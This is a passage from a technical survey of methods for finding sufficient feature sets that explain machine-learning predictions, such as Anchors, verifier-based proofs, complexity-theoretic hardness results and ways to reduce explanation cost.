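| Binarized neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

(A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches determines the prediction. A binarized neural network restricts its weights and activations to two values, which makes it easier to express in logic.) Most of the failures in the first column therefore depended on inputs that conflict with the data, but more than a quarter of the anchors still failed.

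The proven sets also became shorter. For the census data, the smallest sufficient sets for the neural network shrank from an average of 7.5 features to 3.0. Contrast sets grew, because a change to one feature may now require a change to another.

The results depend on the rules being correct. On data held out from training, the rules were about 99 percent accurate on average. That is high for a single rule, but the researchers used nearly 2,000 per dataset, and together these rules could easily have excluded some unusual but real people. The researchers also provide a method for listing the rules that an explanation relies on, so that a person can check them.

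Background knowledge can also produce explanations that are technically sufficient but misleading. Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts yes if at least two of the features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are present. The input has $a$ and $b$ but not $c$. If we know that $a$ and $b$ are always present when $c$ is absent, the absence of $c$ is a sufficient explanation on its own, even though it counts against a yes. Conditional sampling can mislead in the same way.

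### Proofs for neural networks

For ordinary neural networks, the loop is slow because each check takes a long time and an image has hundreds of pixels. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues speed it up by running most of the checks on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and replace their outputs with a range that covers every value those neurons could produce. The smaller network therefore gives a range of scores for each class instead of a single number.

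The ranges always contain the original network's scores. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, the set is sufficient for both networks. If the ranges overlap, the set may still be sufficient for the original network, because merging makes the ranges wider than necessary. The paper's toy network, which predicts class 2, shows both cases:

| Features kept | Neurons merged | Class 1 score | Class 2 score |
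|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | none | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 |
| 2 and 3 | three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 |
| 3 | three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 |
| 3 | two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 |

With three neurons merged, the network is accurate enough to prove that features 2 and 3 are sufficient. It can't prove that feature 3 is sufficient by itself, because the ranges in the third row overlap. Splitting one neuron off again narrows the ranges enough for a proof. (The toy example merges neurons in a simplified way that isn't valid in general. The actual method adds up the ranges differently and comes with a proof.)

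When a check on the smaller network fails, the algorithm tries the counterexample on the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and checks again. It starts with 10 percent of the original neurons and adds another 10 percent at each step, up to the full network. The final set is the same one the ordinary loop would find if it tested the features in the same order.

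Bassan and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They also ran Anchors and Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), the masking method from the previous section, and checked how many of the resulting explanations were sufficient. The table gives averages over 100 images.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the loop on the original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
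| Time with merged neurons | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time for Anchors | 0.56 s | 1.17 s | 0.14 s |
| Time for SIS | 323 s | 554 s | 95 s |
| Anchors' explanations that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS's explanations that were sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

Merging neurons cut the running time by 36 to 56 percent. It helped even more when both versions stopped early. After 100 seconds on a digit, the ordinary loop still kept an average of 409 of the 784 pixels, while the version with merged neurons kept 204. Both sets are already proven sufficient, so a user can stop the search at any point and still have a sufficient set, though it may not be minimal.

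Gains were smaller elsewhere. On a benchmark of medical sentences, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds. The networks are also small by current standards. The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that state-of-the-art models are still too large to verify.

"Sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than in the audits of tabular models, because the pixels outside the explanation can change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10, instead of taking any value. Many of the sets from Anchors and SIS still fail this mild test because the verifier searches for the worst combination of tiny changes. Such combinations often change a neural network's prediction even when random changes of the same size don't, so the low scores partly reflect how fragile the network is. The researchers chose the smaller limit for CIFAR-10 because that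 network wasn't very robust.

The size of the proven sets depends on the limit. For MNIST, they contained 59 pixels on average when each free pixel could change by 0.007, and 219 when it could change by 0.012. The size also depends on the order in which the pixels are tested. At a limit of 0.01, testing the pixels that affect the output least first gave sets of 153 pixels, while going through the image in order gave 231. All of these sets are minimal, but they are not proven sufficient for changes larger than the limit, such as pasting another picture over the free pixels, as Anchors does.

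On traffic signs, 93 percent of the pixels in the proven sets lay within the annotated sign, compared with 60 percent for Anchors. Bassan and colleagues take this to mean that their explanations are better focused. But this is weak evidence of accuracy, since a network may be using the background.

### What does Anchors promise?

Anchors was designed only to find anchors with high precision under a particular distribution, so these audits arguably hold it to a stricter standard than it was meant to meet. An exact audit would report every anchor as wrong even if each had a precision of 0.99. The 99.7 percent figure for German credit is therefore compatible with Anchors working as designed. Testing whether it does would require drawing new completions from the same distribution and measuring the precision again.

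Marques-Silva bases his criticism on the 2018 paper's statement that, given an anchor, changes to the other features "do not matter". Read literally, this means that the anchor is exactly sufficient, which the audits show is usually false. The paper's formal definition is more careful. The audits are a good reason not to read an anchor as a guarantee, but they don't show that its stated precision is wrong.

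Exact guarantees also make explanations longer. For German credit, two features are usually enough, but the set that is always enough has nine. Ignatiev and colleagues still consider their proven sets short enough to interpret, at 15 to 50 percent of the features on average.

The same trade-off appears in Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, a study of linear models that can abstain when they are uncertain. Such a model computes a score $s(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$. It predicts the positive class if the score is above $t_+$, predicts the negative class if it is below $t_-$, and abstains in between. Checking a set $A$ doesn't require a solver here. If feature $j$ can range from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the lowest score that any completion can reach is

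$$s_{\min}(A) = b + \sum_{j\in A} w_j x_j + \sum_{j\notin A} \min(w_j l_j,\, w_j u_j),$$

and the highest, $s_{\max}(A)$, has a maximum in place of the minimum. A positive prediction is safe if $s_{\min}(A)$ is above $t_+$. To find a minimum set, one adds features in order of how much each raises the lowest score, until it passes the threshold.

An abstention is harder to explain because the score has to stay between two thresholds. Keeping a feature may raise the lowest possible score a lot but barely reduce the highest, so there is no single best order in which to keep features. Fernandes and Rocha instead use integer programming, a general technique for optimising yes-or-no choices under constraints. It is slow in the worst case, but it took an average of 0.17 seconds for images of digits with 784 pixels.

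Fernandes and Rocha compared these minimum sets with anchors on ten datasets, treating abstention as a third class for Anchors. They describe the anchors as shorter but unfaithful to the model. However, they measured only size and time, not how many anchors were insufficient. They inferred that the anchors were unfaithful from the method's lack of a formal guarantee.

### Empty rules and conflicting rules

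The difference between usually sufficient and always sufficient is largest when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a fraud detector labels 99 percent of all transactions as normal. The empty rule, "predict normal for every transaction", then has a precision of 0.99 and is the best anchor for every transaction labeled normal, although it mentions no features. A verifier would reject it, since the empty set is sufficient only if the model gives every input the same label.

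When a label is rare, few completions have it, so a rule needs many conditions to become precise. The credit card data in Fernandes and Rocha's study fit this pattern. The model abstained on 0.35 percent of inputs, and Anchors took an average of 33 seconds to explain an abstention but 0.19 seconds to explain a prediction.

Another consequence is that two anchors can contradict each other. Exact sufficient sets for different labels can never apply to the same input, because that input would need both labels. Anchors can overlap in this way because each of them allows exceptions. Let $A$ be a rule that predicts approval and $B$ a rule that predicts refusal, both with a precision of at least $\tau$. Every input to which both rules apply is an exception to one of them, so

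$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) \le (1-\tau)\,\big[\text{cov}(A) + \text{cov}(B)\big].$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, two rules with equal coverage and opposite predictions can share up to a tenth of the inputs each applies to, even when both are as precise as Anchors claims. Someone who collects anchors to get an overall picture of a model may therefore find that some inputs fall under two conflicting rules.

### Ruling out one alternative

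Proven sets are large partly because they have to exclude every other class. People often want to know only why the model didn't predict one particular alternative. A verifier can check this by searching only for completions in which that alternative scores at least as high as the original class.

In the animal model, it takes six features to guarantee that the pit viper is classified as a reptile, but only one to guarantee that "reptile" scores higher than "amphibian". Venom alone is enough, because it gives "reptile" a score of 0.0290 and "amphibian" can't score above 0.0079. The tail is also enough on its own, because it holds "amphibian" at −0.0547 while "reptile" can't fall below −0.0445. The pit viper's anchor includes neither venom nor the tail, which is why it also applies to the toad.

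## Why is the smallest sufficient set hard to find?

An input with $n$ features has $2^n$ subsets. If the features are yes-or-no, a set that keeps $k$ of them has $2^{n-k}$ completions. Testing every completion of every subset takes $3^n$ checks, because each feature is either kept, free and set to yes, or free and set to no. That is about 3.5 billion checks for 20 features, which a computer can manage, but about $5 \times 10^{47}$ checks for 100 features.

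A problem with many possible solutions isn't necessarily hard. A list of 100 names has an enormous number of possible orders, yet a computer can sort it quickly. The remove-and-verify loop also avoids checking most subsets, but it finds a minimal set, which may not be the smallest. To show that no fast method finds the smallest set, researchers compare the search with problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

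### Choosing a set and checking it

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes. P contains those that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP contains those for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the question of whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Finding such values may take a long search, but checking them is quick. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

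PP contains majority questions, such as whether more than half of all choices make a formula true. One example can't settle such a question, and the obvious method is to count the choices that make the formula true. NP with a PP oracle, written $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$, combines NP and PP by guessing a candidate and then asking a majority question about it. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers this question instantly.

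Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that the search for small probabilistic sufficient sets belongs in this last class. Given a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, an input and a limit $k$, they ask whether any set of at most $k$ features has a precision of at least $\tau$ when the other features are set uniformly at random. For every $\tau$ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, this problem is $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-complete, meaning that it is in the class and at least as hard as any other problem there. The result also applies to neural networks, because they can imitate such circuits. The NP part of the difficulty comes from choosing a set, and the PP part from checking its precision.

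The proof starts from a known $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-complete problem, which is to decide whether the first few variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the others make it true. An explanation can only keep or release the values that the input already has, so Wäldchen and colleagues give each of the first few variables a twin and choose an input in which the original is 0 and the twin is 1. Keeping the original then stands for setting the variable to 0, and keeping the twin stands for setting it to 1. Whenever an original and its twin disagree, an extra feature makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so those completions can't change the majority. Anyone who could quickly find small probabilistic sufficient sets could use this translation to solve the formula problem.

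### What sampling can't fix

Checking precision is hard only when it lies very close to the threshold. Suppose we accept either answer for sets with a precision between $\tau - \gamma$ and $\tau$. Then

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln 3}{\gamma^2} \right\rceil$$

random completions give the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3, and repeating the test and taking a majority vote makes an error as unlikely as we like. At $\gamma = 0.05$ one test takes 879 completions, whether the input has ten features or ten thousand. Anchors depends on the same fact when it estimates precision from samples.

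Sampling doesn't help us choose which sets to test, however. For $d$ features and any $\alpha > 0$, Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, even with this tolerance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest possible size unless P = NP. Reporting the whole input already comes within a factor of $d$. With 1,000 features and $\alpha = 0.1$, the theorem rules out guaranteeing a set at most about 500 times the smallest possible size.

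Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish between two extreme cases. Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 features. In the first case, some set of ten features has a precision of at least 0.75. In the second, no set of fewer than 9,990 features reaches a precision of 0.25.

These proofs use artificial models. One such model outputs yes if some of its features solve a puzzle built into it, or if every feature on a long separate list is present. The input being explained has every feature present. If the puzzle has a solution, fixing a few features is enough to keep the output at yes almost always. If it has no solution, an explanation has to fix almost the entire list, because leaving $j$ items free lowers the chance that they are all present to $2^{-j}$. Finding out whether a short explanation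 exists therefore requires finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

This matters to users mainly because a long explanation is poor evidence that a prediction depends on many features, since the method may have missed a much shorter one. Short explanations don't have this problem because their precision is easy to test by sampling, however the method found them.

### Why working one feature at a time can fail

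Practical methods usually add or remove one feature at a time. For example, a model might output yes unless $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so it outputs yes for the input $(1,1)$.

| Features kept | Completions that end in yes | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 of 1 | 1 |

Keeping $x_1$ lowers the precision from 3/4 to 1/2, because the two completions it rules out are both labeled yes. Adding a feature never increases the number of completions with the original label, but it also reduces the total number of completions, so the precision can rise or fall.

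At a threshold of 0.7, a single pass of removals can therefore miss the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the pass removes $x_2$ first. The precision without $x_2$ is 1/2, so $x_2$ is restored. Removing $x_1$ keeps the precision above the threshold, and the pass ends with $\{x_2\}$, even though the empty set also meets the threshold.

A second pass would fix that mistake, but Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a case in which more passes don't help. Their tree has three binary features and predicts yes unless exactly one of them is 0. For the input $(1,1,1)$, keeping all three features gives a precision of 1, and keeping one or two gives 1/2. Keeping none gives 5/8, since the tree predicts yes for five of the eight possible inputs. If the threshold is 0.6, removing any single feature lowers the precision to 1/2, so the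 search stops with all three, although the empty set would meet the threshold.

At a threshold of 1, a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, which makes explanations easy to search for. A lower threshold allows a few exceptions and makes explanations shorter, but adding a feature can then make a sufficient set insufficient, so the search is harder.

### Which models are easier to explain?

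*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. In the table, "easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means that none does under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

| Task | One decision tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is always sufficient | easy | easy | hard |
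| Compute a set's exact precision | easy | hard | hard |
| Find a minimum contrast set | easy | easy | hard |
| Find a minimum sufficient set | hard | easy | harder still |

(The last entry is "harder still" because one has to choose a set and then, for each choice, rule out every counterexample.)

For a single tree, we can easily compute a set's precision by going through the leaves that its completions can reach. If reaching a leaf requires $m$ free yes-or-no features to take particular values, the leaf receives $2^{-m}$ of the completions. When the threshold is 1, the remove-and-verify loop also finds a minimal sufficient set quickly. But if the threshold can be below 1, Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a minimal set for every tree, unless P = NP. Even deciding whether a given set has a smaller subset that does at least as well is NP-hard. Approximation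 doesn't help, because Kozachinskiy's result also applies to single trees, though it needs a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Arenas and colleagues also identify trees in which these sets are easier to find. If only a few features appear both inside and outside any branch, minimal and minimum sets are both easy to find. Minimal sets are also easy to find if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no, as in the first loan model, where having savings or a guarantor never hurts the applicant.

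Linear models have the opposite difficulty. Choosing among features is easy because, as before, they can be sorted. Computing the exact precision is hard, but sampling can estimate it. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) turn this into an algorithm in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*. If a model outputs yes when $\sum_i w_i x_i \ge t$, a feature's score for a yes is $w_i$ if the feature is present and $-w_i$ if it is absent. The signs are reversed for a no. For example, with weights $(5, 1, -3, 2, -1)$ and $t = 5$, the input $(1,0,0,1,1)$ gets a yes, and the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Keeping the top one, two and three features gives precisions of 1/2, 7/8 and 1.

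The precision never falls as we go down the sorted list, so a binary search that samples at each step can find the shortest prefix that passes. To avoid the risk that some prefix has a precision almost exactly at the threshold, the algorithm picks its threshold at random within $\varepsilon$ of the one requested. With high probability, the result is a minimum set for the shifted threshold. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in $1/\varepsilon$.

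However, a small change in the required precision can greatly change the size of the smallest sufficient set. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 features in which the first has a weight of 1,000, the rest have a weight of 1, and the output is yes when the total reaches 1,250. If every feature is present, a set that always preserves the yes needs the first feature and 250 others. The first feature alone has a precision above 0.999999, because it fails only if fewer than 250 of 999 coin flips come up heads. The algorithm also assumes that every free feature is a fair coin flip, and the sorting argument no longer works if some features are more common than others. Removing features one at a time is more robust, since for linear models it always ends in a minimal set if the features are independent.

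An additive model extends a linear one by giving each feature its own curve and adding up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) distinguishes the same tasks for these models, namely finding a minimum set, checking a set and counting completions. If each feature has only a few possible values, we can still compute the lowest score that any completion can reach, so checking a set and ranking the features stay easy. Computing the exact precision stays hard, because every linear model is also additive.

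Combining models quickly removes these advantages. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, two linear models are enough to make all the tasks in the table hard. One can require a weighted sum to be at least a certain number and the other can require it to be at most that number, so the sum must equal it. Finding values that add up to an exact total is an NP-complete problem. A few trees are easier to handle. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, so a program can check a set by going through them all. Finding a minimum sufficient set is still hard, as it is for one tree. Making the individual models smaller doesn't help if there are many of them.

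### One set for every input

An auditor may want to know which features a model relies on in general. A natural measure is a set's precision averaged over all inputs, which is the chance that two random inputs get the same label if they agree on the features in the set. In the two-feature example, keeping $x_1$ lowers the precision for $(1,1)$ by 1/4 but raises it by 1/4 for each of the other three inputs, so the average rises from 5/8 to 3/4.

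Bassan and colleagues proved in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that adding a feature never lowers this average, for any model and any distribution. Keeping another feature splits each group of matching inputs into smaller groups, whose labels are on average no more mixed than those of the original group. Removing features one at a time therefore always leads to a minimal set. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that is fast to run. But finding a minimal set for a single input is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a fixed dataset.

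They also show that adding features one at a time gives a set within a known factor of the minimum size, if the features are independent and the dataset is fixed. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a dataset covers only a tiny part of a large input space, so the chosen features may miss interactions that appear elsewhere. Suppose the label depends on whether an even number of three particular features are present. Knowing one or two of them doesn't help predict the label, so a search that adds one feature at a time has no basis for picking any of them.

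Their method, the spectral explainer, looks for such groups directly. It codes the labels as 1 and −1 and writes the model as a weighted sum of patterns, each of which depends on a particular group of features. With independent features, the squared weights add up to 1, and

$$\text{average precision of } A = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \sum_{G \subseteq A} w_G^2\Big),$$

where $w_G^2$ is the total squared weight of the patterns for group $G$. In the two-feature example, the four groups (neither feature, each one alone, and both) each have a squared weight of 1/4. Keeping nothing gives $\frac12(1+\frac14) = \frac58$, and keeping $x_1$ gives $\frac12(1+\frac12) = \frac34$, as before.

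The algorithm queries the model to find the large weights, discards features that contribute little to them, and tries every small combination of the rest. With high probability, it finds a set of at most $k$ features whose average precision is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. The computation required grows polynomially with the number of features but very quickly with $k$. Koriche and Bounia cite earlier work indicating that even this kind of approximation is infeasible for single inputs.

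One test of the spectral explainer used an artificial model in which a decoy feature helps by itself, but a perfect explanation needs a group of features that help only when all of them are present. The spectral explainer found the right set in all 40 runs. A search that added one feature at a time picked the decoy and got stuck in 28 of the 30 runs with sets of three or more features. The difference was much smaller on neural networks trained on nine public datasets, where the spectral explainer found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the one-at-a-time search in 211. On the five datasets reported in detail, the one-at-a-time search's worst result was only 0.018 below the best possible average precision.

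The experiments used a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires, so the good results don't depend on the formal guarantee. The method also assumes that features are independent, which is often false for real tabular data. And a set chosen for all inputs doesn't explain why the model refused a particular loan applicant. For a model of German credit data, the best three features were the status of the checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100. Two random applicants who match on all three get the same prediction about 75 percent of the time.

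### Are trained models as hard as the worst case?

The hardness theorems show that no fast algorithm succeeds on every model and every input. They don't establish how often an algorithm fails on models that people actually train, and there is no reason to expect those models to encode the hard problems used in the proofs. The theorems also describe how computation grows with the number of features, so they matter little for a table with 12 columns, which form only 4,096 subsets.

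In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence for decision trees. They removed features one at a time until no single removal kept the precision above the threshold, then checked whether the resulting set was truly minimal. On seven public datasets, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, it was minimal in 96.4 to 100 percent of cases. On average, the sets had at most 0.2 more features than the minimum sets an exact solver found. So the trap in the three-feature tree exists in practice but seems to be rare. However, these were small problems, because the search started from only the features tested on the input's path through the tree, which numbered 5 to 12 on average.

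Izza and colleagues ran Anchors on the same trees, with uniformly random completions and a threshold of 0.95. On six of the seven datasets, its rules were 1.6 to 7.6 times as long as the minimum sets. The gap was largest for a spam filter, where the rules averaged 28 features and the minimum sets 3.7. Anchors had a harder task because it could only query the model, whereas the other methods could read the tree and ignore every feature off the input's path. Short explanations were easy to find by reading the tree, but a search that relied on queries often missed them.

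## What does an explanation cost, and what cuts the cost?

The hardness results describe worst cases. In practice, the cost of an explanation is the number of queries multiplied by the cost of each query. For Anchors, the number of queries is roughly

$$\sum_{\text{rounds}} (\text{candidate rules}) \times (\text{average completions per candidate}).$$

A greedy search that explains a hundred-word review with a four-word rule compares 100 candidates in the first round, then 99, 98 and 97, for a total of 394. At an average of 100 completions per candidate, that is 39,400 queries. With a beam of ten rules, the search can compare up to 2,995 candidates, which takes about 300,000 queries. Tables need far fewer queries. A greedy search for a rule with three conditions in a 12-column table compares only 33 candidates, which takes 3,300 queries at the same average.

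Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, estimate that the average cost grows in proportion to

$$k \cdot n \log n \cdot \log(n/\tau) \cdot T$$

for a rule with $k$ conditions, an input with $n$ features and a model that takes time $T$ per query. By this formula, going from 100 words to 200 makes each round about 2.6 times as expensive.

### The price of a close call

The average of 100 completions hides a large spread, because some rules are much harder to judge than others. If a rule's true precision is $p$, the number of completions needed to tell it apart from the threshold $\tau$ is about

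$$N \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{d(p,\tau)},$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error and $d$ is the KL divergence that Anchors uses for its confidence bounds. For a threshold of 0.95, this gives:

| True precision | Completions at $\delta = 0.05$ | Completions at $\delta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 145 | 25 |
| 0.94 | 3,020 | 515 |
| 0.96 | 2,660 | 453 |
| 0.99 | 121 | 21 |

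A rule with a precision of 0.94 takes about 21 times as many completions as one with 0.90, although few readers would care whether the true figure is 0.94 or 0.95. If the model answers 20 queries a second, this one decision takes two and a half minutes. Accepting either answer for rules very close to the threshold would avoid most of that expense. (The real algorithm needs more completions than the table shows, because its bounds also allow for the number of candidates and for repeated checking.)

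CEM has no close calls of this kind, since its number of steps is fixed in advance. At the settings in *Explanations based on the Missing*, it runs nine searches of 1,000 steps for each half of the explanation, or 18,000 steps per input. It runs all nine even if the first succeeds, because a later one may find a smaller change. Each step takes a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to get the gradient, plus the computation for an autoencoder if CEM uses one. Without access to gradients, an explanation takes much more computation. MACEM, the version that estimates gradients from queries, needs one query per step for the current input and one for each random direction. With ten directions, the same 18,000 steps would take 198,000 queries.

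### From a fifth of a second to nine minutes

Yu, Liu and Zhang timed Anchors and their faster version, MAnchors, on six models. The datasets were income data on 1,600 people, 2,100 film reviews for sentiment analysis, and 2,000 photographs in ten categories. The times are averages per explanation.

| Model | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× | 46% |
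| Income, neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income, random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× | 54% |
| Sentiment, random forest | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69× | 32% |
| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92× | 47% |
| Sentiment, Llama 3 8B | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74× | 87% |

The choice of model affects how long an explanation takes at least as much as the type of data does. On the same income data, explaining the random forest took 47 times as long as explaining the boosted trees. Anchors would need twelve and a half days to explain the predictions of Llama, a language model with eight billion parameters, on all 2,100 reviews one after another, and MAnchors would need about 34 hours.

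These times may be too low for someone who wants the confidence Ribeiro and colleagues asked for. Yu and colleagues set $\delta = 0.6$ and describe this as the default for Anchors, but the original experiments used 0.05. Taken literally, $\delta = 0.6$ requires only 40 percent confidence that a rule meets the precision threshold. By the formula above, using 0.05 would multiply the completions by 5.9. The real increase would be smaller, since $\delta$ is only one term in the algorithm's bounds. Both methods ran with the same setting, so the comparison is still fair.

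### Starting from an old rule

Anchors starts every search with an empty rule, even if it has just explained a very similar input. MAnchors keeps a cache of general rules from earlier searches. When a new input arrives, it looks for the most similar input in the cache. If nothing is similar enough, it runs Anchors in full and stores an intermediate rule from that search, with a precision of at least 0.8 but below 0.95. These intermediate rules are short and have high coverage, so they are easier to reuse than finished ones.

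If the cache does contain a similar input, MAnchors adapts that input's rule in two stages. The first, called the horizontal transformation, replaces each condition with the closest match in the new input. For example, the rule for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" might require the word "best", which doesn't appear in "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". The nearest word there is "nice", so the adapted rule requires that instead. For text, MAnchors measures closeness with a language model, and for images it compares superpixels using the explained model's internal representation. The second stage uses a small number of samples to remove conditions that contribute little.

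The vertical transformation is the ordinary Anchors search, except that it starts with the adapted rule and adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95. Suppose a greedy search on a thirty-word sentence would end with four words. Starting from nothing, it compares 30, 29, 28 and 27 candidates, or 114 in total. Starting with two suitable words, it compares only 28 and 27, or 55 in total. That would roughly halve the computation, which is about the reduction Yu and colleagues measured for most of their models.

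The much larger gain for Llama is harder to explain. Yu and colleagues point out that sampling takes up a smaller share of the running time when the model is fast, and that filling the cache takes up a larger share when the test set is small. But the number of samples fell by only 32 percent for the random forest and by 87 percent for Llama, although both classified reviews from the same dataset. Neither the speed of the model nor the size of the dataset accounts for that difference. With Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the speed-up was 4.56-fold on one text dataset and 2.91-fold on another, so a factor of eight isn't typical even of language models.

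MAnchors finishes with the same precision test as Anchors, so the saving doesn't come from less precise rules. However, its rules tend to be longer and cover fewer inputs. For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average rule grew from 4.34 words to 5.39. This happens when the borrowed conditions don't suit the new input well and the search has to add more. Yu and colleagues had chosen their settings to keep the average change in coverage below 10 percent, but for Gemma on film reviews coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13, nearly a quarter. Requiring a closer match before reusing a rule reduces the problem, but then more inputs need the full search.

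Caching also has a drawback that these averages don't measure. The rule for an input depends on which inputs came before it, so two people who ask about the same prediction on different days may get different explanations. Anchors already has some of this variability because it samples at random, and a cache adds another source.

### Grouping features and explaining in bulk

Using fewer features is the simplest way to reduce the number of candidates. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features if each pixel is one, but dividing it into 50 superpixels reduces the first round of Anchors to 50 candidates. The explanation then can't show which part of a superpixel matters, and it depends on where the segmentation program drew the boundaries.

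A verifier can test features in groups without making the final explanation coarser. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the remove-and-verify loop that tries to free a whole group of features with one call. If the call fails, the loop splits the group and tries the parts. If only one of an input's 1,024 features has to stay fixed, repeated halving finds it in at most 21 calls, whereas the ordinary loop takes 1,024. But if every feature has to stay fixed, halving takes up to 2,047 calls. Grouping therefore saves calls when most features are irrelevant, and it helps to group the features that seem least important. Calls on large groups can also be slower, because they leave more of the input free. If a call runs out of time, the loop treats it as a failure, so the final set is still sufficient but may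 not be minimal.

Someone who wants an overall picture of a model may need anchors for an entire dataset. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024) address this in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. According to Yu, Liu and Zhang, they tune the internal parameters of Anchors and filter the candidates, which relaxes the precision requirement and leaves some inputs unexplained. That may be acceptable for finding the words that matter most across thousands of reviews, but it doesn't make a single explanation faster or help a person whose case was skipped.

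### Doing the work in advance

Another option is to do some work upfront so that every later explanation takes little computation. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) train a decision tree to imitate the model and translate its branches into linear constraints. A constraint solver can then explain a prediction by listing the conditions on the input's path through the tree, without querying the original model again. Users can add their own constraints, such as requiring a proposed change to leave race and sex alone, with little increase in running time.

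State, Ruggieri and Turini compared this tool with Anchors on 100 people from the census income data. The table shows the results when both methods had to reach a confidence of 0.95 and the trees were limited to a depth of three or five.

| | Anchors | Tree, depth 3 | Tree, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs explained | 100% | 70% | 76% |
| Average number of conditions | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Precision | 0.930 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
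| Coverage | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Time | 0.303 s | 0.009 s | 0.010 s |

The tree is about 30 times as fast, and its rules look better on both precision and coverage. But those averages leave out the quarter or more of inputs for which the tree gave no answer, either because its prediction differed from the model's or because its confidence was too low. These are probably harder cases, and Anchors had to explain them too. State and colleagues attribute the rise in coverage at stricter confidence levels to the smaller number of answers. Allowing a confidence of 0.80 raised the share explained by the deeper tree to 92 percent.

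The times also exclude preparing the tree. If that took a minute, it would take about 200 explanations to make up the time. The solver also explains the tree, not the model, and the two agreed on 92 to 95 percent of inputs. State and colleagues have demonstrated the tool only on tabular data and yes-or-no decisions, where a small tree can imitate the model reasonably well. A tree that splits on individual pixels would imitate an image classifier much less accurately.

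The self-explaining networks of Bassan, Eliav and Gur do the preparation while the model is trained. Explaining a prediction then requires no search, so it takes less computation than with any other method here. The drawbacks are the small loss of accuracy and the few failed sets seen earlier on handwritten digits. The method also requires control over the training, so a bank that already has a model would have to replace it, and could not use the new one to find out why the old one refused an applicant last year.

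### Networks that are easier to verify

Proofs cost far more than samples, but some networks make them cheaper. An additive network gives each feature its own small neural network and adds up the outputs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this structure to find a minimum sufficient set in two stages:

1. For each feature, a verifier estimates how far the feature could lower the total if it changed within the allowed range. The estimates only have to be accurate enough to put the features in order, and all the features can go through this stage in parallel.
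2. A binary search finds how many of the features at the top of the list have to stay. For 32 features, this takes about five calls on the whole network, compared with 32 for the remove-and-verify loop.

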